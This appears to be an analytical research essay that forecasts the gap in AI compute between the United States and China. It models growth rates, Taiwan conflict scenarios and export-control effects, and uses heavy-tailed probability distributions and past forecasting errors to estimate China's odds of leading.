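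China's past successes in chipmaking suggest a similar timescale. Between 2015 and 2025, its production of mature chips grew about 12% a year relative to the rest of the world's. At that rate, a tenfold gap would take almost 20 years to close. CXMT's DRAM capacity has grown about 31% a year relative to everyone else's since 2024, a rate that would close the same gap in eight or nine years.

If China began to catch up in 2030 from a tenfold deficit, and the ratio of Chinese to American compute grew 1.5-fold a year, China would reach parity in late 2035. At 1.25-fold a year, it would reach parity in 2040. If China couldn't begin to catch up until it had its own EUV machines in 2037, the dates would be about 2043 and 2047. China could have the largest training run years before it reached national parity. If its leading developer could put three times as large a share of national compute into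 one run as its American rival, a tenfold national gap would be only a 3.3-fold gap between the runs. With the ratio growing 1.25-fold a year, China would close the gap between the runs in a little over five years, compared with about ten for the national gap.

A slowdown in America would make it much easier for China's compute to grow quickly relative to America's. While American compute grows 2.5-fold a year, China needs 3.75-fold growth to reach a relative rate of 1.5. If American growth slowed to 1.25-fold because of power shortages or a lack of money, China would need less than 1.9-fold. This is the best reason to think China's chances are higher in the 2030s than now.

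China would still have to build a very large chip industry. Suppose the United States starts with 100 units of compute and grows 25% a year, while China starts with 10 and grows 87.5%. In the first year the United States adds 25 units and China adds fewer than 9. China adds more than the United States from the fourth year on. Its total passes the American total in the sixth year, when it adds 2.7 times as much as the United States. If China only matched American chip production, the absolute gap in total compute would never close, although it would shrink as a percentage of the American total.

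### Allies, money and AI that helps build more AI

In the 2030s, China will have to compete with better machines and chips than today's. ASML keeps improving its tools, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's three memory suppliers to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on factories through 2030. China also has to replace suppliers from many countries at once. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nanometers is already more than 11 times China's 7-nanometer capacity.

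The United States is also exposed because it relies on allies and foreign materials. China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals and makes about 79% of the world's germanium, which is needed for the optical fiber in data centers. New rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years to open. Restrictions on these materials could slow American construction even if China did not increase its chip production.

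American companies have far more money. JPMorganChase puts their spending on AI at $490 billion in 2025, about ten times the third phase of China's chip fund. But it warns that AI has not yet produced the economy-wide productivity gains that would justify this investment, and that fears of a bubble persist. If investors pulled back, the growth of American compute could slow sharply. Companies in China would probably suffer too, but state funding might protect Chinese chipmakers.

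The American lead could also reinforce itself. More compute lets a country's developers train better AI, which can design faster chips, run factories more efficiently and earn money to buy more compute. The AI Futures Project modeled a case in which AI multiplied the research workforce a thousandfold and made every worker as good as the best human researchers. Progress in the model sped up only 25-fold, because researchers had too little compute to test their ideas. If that is right, automated research would benefit the country with the most compute more than the country with the most scientists.

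Much of that benefit would come from better algorithms, which make each FLOP more useful but don't add compute. To widen the gap in compute itself, AI would have to improve chips or speed up the construction of factories and power plants, and both involve physical work and testing that take time. China could also use AI this way, and its lithography engineers may gain more from it than ASML's if the Chinese engineers have more known problems left to solve.

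China's chances of leading depend heavily on when AI starts rapidly improving itself. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected this to happen in 2027–28, when China would still depend on foreign chips and the United States could turn its lead in compute into a lead in research. If it happened in the mid-2030s instead, China might already make large numbers of its own chips, and automated research could speed up China's efforts to catch up as much as it sped up American progress.

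## How do heavy tails change the odds and the size of the gap?

Greater uncertainty about the future compute ratio raises China's chance of leading, even if the central estimate stays the same. It also makes a tenfold gap more likely in at least one direction. To quantify these effects, a forecaster has to replace the single estimate of the log ratio with a probability distribution over its possible values.

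### A twofold lead with a wide spread

Suppose a forecaster's median is a twofold American lead, a log ratio of 0.3. The forecaster is very unsure and chooses a spread of 0.6, so values within one spread of the median run from a twofold Chinese lead (−0.3) to an eightfold American lead (0.9). These numbers are only illustrative.

Under a bell curve, the odds depend on how many spreads separate an outcome from the median:

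distance in spreads = (log ratio of the outcome − median) ÷ spread

Under a bell curve, China has a 31% chance of leading, because parity is half a standard deviation below the median. A tenfold American lead is 1.17 standard deviations above the median, and the chance of one at least that large is 12%. A tenfold Chinese lead is 2.17 standard deviations below the median, and the chance of one at least that large is 1.5%.

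The Student t distribution is the usual heavy-tailed alternative to the bell curve. It looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but its probabilities shrink far more slowly toward the extremes. A number called the degrees of freedom sets how heavy the tails are. The table uses three, which gives very heavy tails. With 30 or more, the distribution is almost a bell curve.

| Outcome | Bell curve, spread 0.6 | Student t, same scale | Student t, same standard deviation |
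|---|---|---|---|
| China leads | 31% | 33% | 23% |
| US leads at least tenfold | 12% | 16% | 7% |
| China leads at least tenfold | 1.5% | 6% | 1.7% |
| US leads at least a hundredfold | 0.2% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| China leads at least a hundredfold | 0.006% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

With the same scale, the Student t distribution barely changes either country's chance of leading but quadruples the chance of a tenfold Chinese lead. Its standard deviation is also larger, at 1.04 instead of 0.6, because extreme values strongly affect this measure of spread.

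The last column uses a smaller scale, which brings the standard deviation back to 0.6. China's chance of leading then falls to 23%, because a heavy-tailed distribution with a given standard deviation has more of its probability near the median. Heavy tails therefore improve the trailing country's odds only if the forecaster adds them without narrowing the middle, which increases total uncertainty.

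### Why averages mislead

In the bell-curve case, the mean ratio of US to Chinese compute is 5.2, while the median is 2. The 12% of outcomes in which the US has more than ten times as much compute as China account for 59% of the mean.

Dividing China's compute by America's instead gives a mean ratio of 1.3, so each country seems to be ahead "on average". The median ratios, 2 and 0.5, describe the same twofold American lead.

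Under the Student t distribution, both means are infinite. Each step of 1 in the log ratio multiplies the ratio by ten, but far from the median it reduces the probability by much less than a factor of ten. More extreme outcomes therefore add more to the mean, and the total grows without limit. A simulation would still give a finite average, but a few extreme draws would determine it, and the next simulation could give a very different one.

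Farmer and Lafond (2015) faced a similar problem when forecasting the cost of technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* Because the true trend is uncertain, the expected cost in their model grows without limit at long horizons, so they forecast the median.

Quantiles, the values below which a given share of outcomes falls, describe the size of the gap better. With a bell curve, the middle 80% of outcomes run from a threefold Chinese lead to a twelvefold American lead. With a Student t distribution of the same scale, they run from a nearly fivefold Chinese lead to a nineteenfold American lead.

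### Rising odds without any catching up

A forecast for 2035 should have a wider spread than one for 2027, because more can happen by then. If the log ratio receives an independent random shock each year, the spread grows with the square root of the number of years. After four years it is twice the one-year spread, and after nine years it is three times as wide.

The table starts from a tenfold American lead and a yearly spread of 0.3 in the base-10 logarithm of the compute ratio, so a typical shock doubles or halves the ratio. The median lead stays tenfold in the "fixed" columns. In the "falling" columns, its logarithm drops by 0.1 a year, as it would if China's yearly growth factor were 1.26 times America's.

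| Years ahead | Spread | China leads, fixed | China leads, falling | China leads tenfold, fixed | China leads tenfold, falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.1% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 5% | 16% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 13% | 46% | 1.3% | 11% |
| 16 | 1.2 | 20% | 69% | 5% | 37% |

If the median stays fixed, China's chance of having more compute rises from 0.04% to 13% in nine years, even though the forecaster expects no catching up. The chance that the American lead exceeds a hundredfold also rises from 0.04% to 13%. Widening the distribution alone can never raise China's chance to 50%. China becomes the favorite only if the median shifts, and with the falling median this happens after ten years.

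The two cases differ more clearly in the chance of a tenfold American lead. That chance stays at 50% when the median is fixed, but when the median falls, it drops from 37% after one year to 16% after nine.

The 25% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave China for 2035 is consistent with either explanation. If their spread was 0.9, their median forecast for 2035 was still a fourfold American lead. A higher chance for China in 2035 than in 2030 is therefore poor evidence that forecasters expect it to overtake the United States.

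Farmer and Lafond compare solar panels with an imaginary competitor that starts at a third of the price and on average gets no cheaper. After about 11 years, solar becomes more likely to be the cheaper of the two, whether the competitor's price is steady or erratic. A more erratic price raises solar's chances before that date and lowers them afterward. By the same logic, if a forecaster expects China to pass the United States in 2036, greater uncertainty should make them less confident about who will lead before and after that year, but should not change the year itself.

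### How large are forecast errors in technology?

Past technologies give some idea of whether the assumed yearly spread of 0.3 is reasonable. Farmer and Lafond collected cost data on 53 of them, including transistors and beer. They repeatedly picked a past year, calculated the trend from the five yearly changes before it, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

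The typical yearly shock, converted to base-10 logarithms, was 0.10 for transistors, 0.14 for hard disks and 0.17 for DRAM memory. If each country's compute had independent shocks as large as DRAM's, the ratio would have a yearly spread of 0.23, and China's chance after nine years with a fixed median would be 8% instead of 13%. The spread would be even smaller if some shocks hit both countries equally, as cheaper chips everywhere would, because those shocks cancel out of the ratio.

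But technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. In natural logarithms, the yearly shock was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. The world's AI compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so if the same relation held for it, the shock would be 0.31 in base-10 logarithms. This makes 0.3 plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the calculation applies a finding about costs to a quantity of chips and extrapolates slightly beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data.

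An estimate for 2030 implies a lower yearly spread. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that chip production could supply about 100 million H100e for the largest training run by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. If that is a 90% range, the yearly spread is about 0.16. However, the estimate covers the world's supply and doesn't address how governments might redirect it.

The square-root rule also leaves out ignorance of the trend itself. If a forecaster estimates the trend from a few past years, any mistake in it grows in proportion to time. Farmer and Lafond's formula includes both sources of error:

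spread = yearly spread × √(years ahead + years ahead² ÷ years of data)

The next table applies this formula to a tenfold American lead with a flat estimated trend, assuming five years of data and a yearly spread of 0.3. The last column replaces the bell curve with a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, because a forecaster also has to estimate the yearly spread from the same five years.

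| Years ahead | China leads, random shocks only | With an uncertain trend | With an uncertain trend and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 5% | 11% | 14% |
| 9 | 13% | 25% | 27% |

At one year, almost all the increase comes from the heavy tails. At nine years, the uncertain trend adds 12 percentage points and the heavy tails add only two. A forecaster interested in the 2030s should therefore spend more effort estimating China's relative growth rate than the shape of the distribution.

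In tests on real technologies, squared errors were about twice what even this formula predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Doubling the squared errors here would raise China's chance after nine years from 25% to 32%. It would also give a 32% chance of an American lead above a hundredfold. That seems too high, which suggests that we know more than five years of data and a yearly spread of 0.3 imply.

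### How well have forecasters predicted AI?

Recent forecasts about AI have missed by large factors within one or two years, mostly by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public expected the least progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much.

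Todd's record shows that an informed forecaster can be wrong. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026. It reached 94% in September. Of the five formal forecasts he scored, three fell within his stated intervals, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, but OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026.

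Revenue is more closely related to compute than test scores are. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines forecasts from 421 people. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The error is 0.28 in base-10 logarithms, about the size of the yearly shock assumed above. Part of it came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. A forecaster who used the correct starting figure and assumed threefold growth would have predicted $19.2 billion, an error of 0.20. The same people did well on most of the benchmark questions, so AI forecasts are not always this far off.

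These errors don't translate directly into errors about the compute ratio. If American and Chinese compute both grow twice as fast as expected, the ratio stays the same. In the 2026 forecast of China's sources of compute, which is a more direct test, the large errors about imports and domestic production offset each other.

Todd attributes his early misses to often choosing a number halfway between two possible trends. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the slower one, and it stayed on the faster one. A forecaster of the compute ratio faces a similar choice between a future in which China stays short of advanced chips and one in which it learns to make them. The forecast may need two peaks, one for each future, with a low probability for the values in between.

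### War or blockade over Taiwan

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan, so a conflict there could interrupt the growth of American compute. As of October 2025, the 883 people who had answered casens's Metaculus question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) gave a 12% chance of such an invasion by 2028. A smaller group gave a 13% chance that China would control at least half of Taiwan before 2030.

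American officials now consider a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). An anti-corruption campaign has delayed the Chinese military's preparations, and Beijing wants to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials expect the risk to rise if the ruling party wins a fourth term.

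The 90 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) thought a blockade was more likely, giving it a 40% chance before 2030 and 70% before 2035. The consensus on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* was far lower in November 2025, at 1% for the next six months. A constant 1% every six months would add up to only 8% over four years. Either the Metaculus group expects most of the risk to come late in the decade, or the two groups disagree widely.

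The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan could start before either government cares much about advanced AI, though most AI forecasts treat such a war as a war about AI. A forecaster who agrees should not make the chance of war depend on how fast AI progresses.

Even if the United States stopped receiving new chips, China would need years to take the lead. If the world has 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 and the United States received 78% of the year's new chips, about 38 million are in the United States. China has about 5 million if it has kept its 10% share. Suppose the United States then gets no new chips, while China adds a generous 3 million in the first year and 50% more each year after that. The United States would go from having nearly eight times as much compute as China to three times as much in two years, and China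 would pass it in the fifth. Chinese factories depend on foreign machines, parts and memory, so a war would probably slow them too.

### Other events that could move the ratio

A Chinese lithography breakthrough would change the growth rate of China's compute long before it changed the total. AI Futures Project argues that anyone who expects commercial-scale Chinese lithography machines of either advanced type in the 2020s needs a strong justification. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts China's output of deep-ultraviolet machines at five a year, against 130 for ASML, although Chinese toolmakers already outsell the American company KLA in equipment for etching and depositing layers. China's new extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light source also has to run stably for long periods, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026).

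Reversing export controls would have a faster but limited effect. Selling China 3 million H200s a year would roughly halve the American lead, lowering the log ratio by 0.3. An investment collapse that hit only one side could change the ratio by that much every year, for example if American compute grew 1.25-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold while China's kept growing 2.5-fold. A worldwide collapse might leave the ratio unchanged.

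A national project would change the size of a country's largest training run but not the country's total compute, so the gap between the largest American and Chinese runs could depend heavily on which government started one. If the United States had five times as much compute as China, and China pooled two thirds of its compute in one project, the leading American developer would have 1.5 to 2 times as much as that project. If the United States pooled two thirds of its compute instead, and the leading Chinese developer still had 22% of China's, the American project would have 15 times as much as that developer.

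Limits on training could also produce very different results, depending on who accepts them. A treaty with one cap for both countries would push the largest runs toward parity. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a formal agreement on limits before 2029 at 7%.

If the United States limited training compute and China did not, China could take a large lead with a modest amount of hardware. Suppose American law capped runs at 10^26 FLOP and a Chinese developer trained a model with 10^27. Hardware equal to about 430,000 H100s could do this in ninety days at 30% utilization with 16-bit numbers. That is around 15% of the hardware Chinese firms can already use. Metaculus' question *US restricts compute before 2026?* resolved "no", but the forecast shown beside it gives a 39.9% chance of American restrictions on compute capacity before 2050. Most such restrictions would presumably be milder than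 the cap in this example.

| Event | Published probability | Rough effect on the log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Taiwan | 12% by 2028 | −0.4 after two years without new American chips |
| Blockade of Taiwan | 40% before 2030, 70% before 2035 | As above if it stops all chips, less if it is short |
| Early Chinese EUV production | None | A gradual fall over many years |
| Sales of 3 million H200s a year to China | None | −0.3 |
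| Investment collapse in the US only | None | −0.3 a year |
| Chinese national project | None | −0.4 to −0.5, for the largest run |
| American national project | None | +0.4 to +0.5, for the largest run |
| Treaty with an equal cap on training runs | 7% before 2029, for any formal limits | Toward 0, for the largest run |
| American limits on compute | 39.9% before 2050 | Negative, by an amount that depends on the limit |

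Multiplying the two columns together would be a mistake because the events overlap. A war over Taiwan, for example, could also cause an investment collapse and end all chip sales to China. Such combinations are a good reason to expect heavier tails than independent yearly shocks would give.

### Lopsided risks

More of these events favor China than the United States, so a realistic distribution may have a longer tail on the Chinese side. Suppose there is an 85% chance that nothing dramatic happens, in which case the median American lead is sixfold (log ratio 0.8, spread 0.4), and a 15% chance that a disaster for American supply puts China about threefold ahead (log ratio −0.5, spread 0.6). The table compares this mixture with a single bell curve that has the same mean log ratio and standard deviation.

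| Outcome | Mixture of two futures | Single bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| China leads | 14% | 17% |
| US leads at least tenfold | 26% | 27% |
| China leads at least tenfold | 3% | 0.6% |

The mixture makes a Chinese lead slightly less likely but a tenfold Chinese lead five times as likely. Its median is a fivefold American lead, but averaging its log ratios and converting back gives only a fourfold lead, because the rare disasters pull the average down. When the distribution is skewed, even the average of the logarithms is not a safe substitute for the median.

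The July 2025 Metaculus forecast of the 2030 gap in FLOP has a similar shape, although its numbers look out of date. Forecasters put 16.6% of the probability below 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes every outcome in which an authoritarian country leads. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale with the same quartiles would put only 8% there. At the top of the scale, forecasters put 11.3%, close to the bell curve's 12.5%.

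The longer tail could instead be on the American side, with leads of thirtyfold or more, if AI speeds up research enough for the leading country to pull further ahead.

### When are heavy tails justified?

Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in the yearly shocks. When they simulated heavy-tailed shocks, forecast errors grew mainly at short horizons, because the sum of many shocks starts to resemble a bell curve. Their method uses a Student t distribution because a few years of data are too few to measure the spread of the shocks precisely, and its tails get thinner as data accumulate. This is a good reason to use it for American and Chinese AI compute, which analysts have measured carefully for only a few years.

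However, their data can't settle the question for compute. They dropped 13 technologies that had shown no significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. They also studied costs rather than production, which they suspect departs from steady exponential growth more often than costs do. For example, a blockade can stop chip shipments without changing what a chip costs to make.

The better argument for heavy tails is a specific event, such as a blockade, with a plausible probability and an effect that can be calculated. Without such an event, choosing three degrees of freedom instead of ten is a guess. That choice has little effect on the odds of who leads but can multiply the odds of an extreme gap. In the worked case with a twofold American lead, China's chance of leading was between 23% and 33% under all three distributions, while its chance of a tenfold lead ranged from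 1.5% to 6%.

Heavy tails can also assign probability to outcomes that can't happen. The Student t distribution with the same scale gave a 1.6% chance of a hundredfold Chinese lead in national compute in 2030. The United States already has about 38 million H100e, so unless those chips disappeared, China would need 3.8 billion, but the whole world will have about 2 billion at the end of 2030 if its stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. Even a tenfold Chinese lead would take 380 million H100e, and the optimistic estimate of Huawei's output in 2030 is 12 to 18 million.

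A tenfold Chinese lead in national totals by 2030 is close to impossible. A tenfold Chinese lead in the largest training run is conceivable by then if American developers stop making large runs and Chinese developers continue. Physical limits rule out much less by the late 2030s, because most of the chips that will matter then don't exist yet. A tenfold American lead needs no unusual event at either date. If the median stays at today's sevenfold American lead in national totals and the yearly spread is 0.3, the United States has a 43% chance of leading at least tenfold at the end of 2035, and China has a 2% chance.
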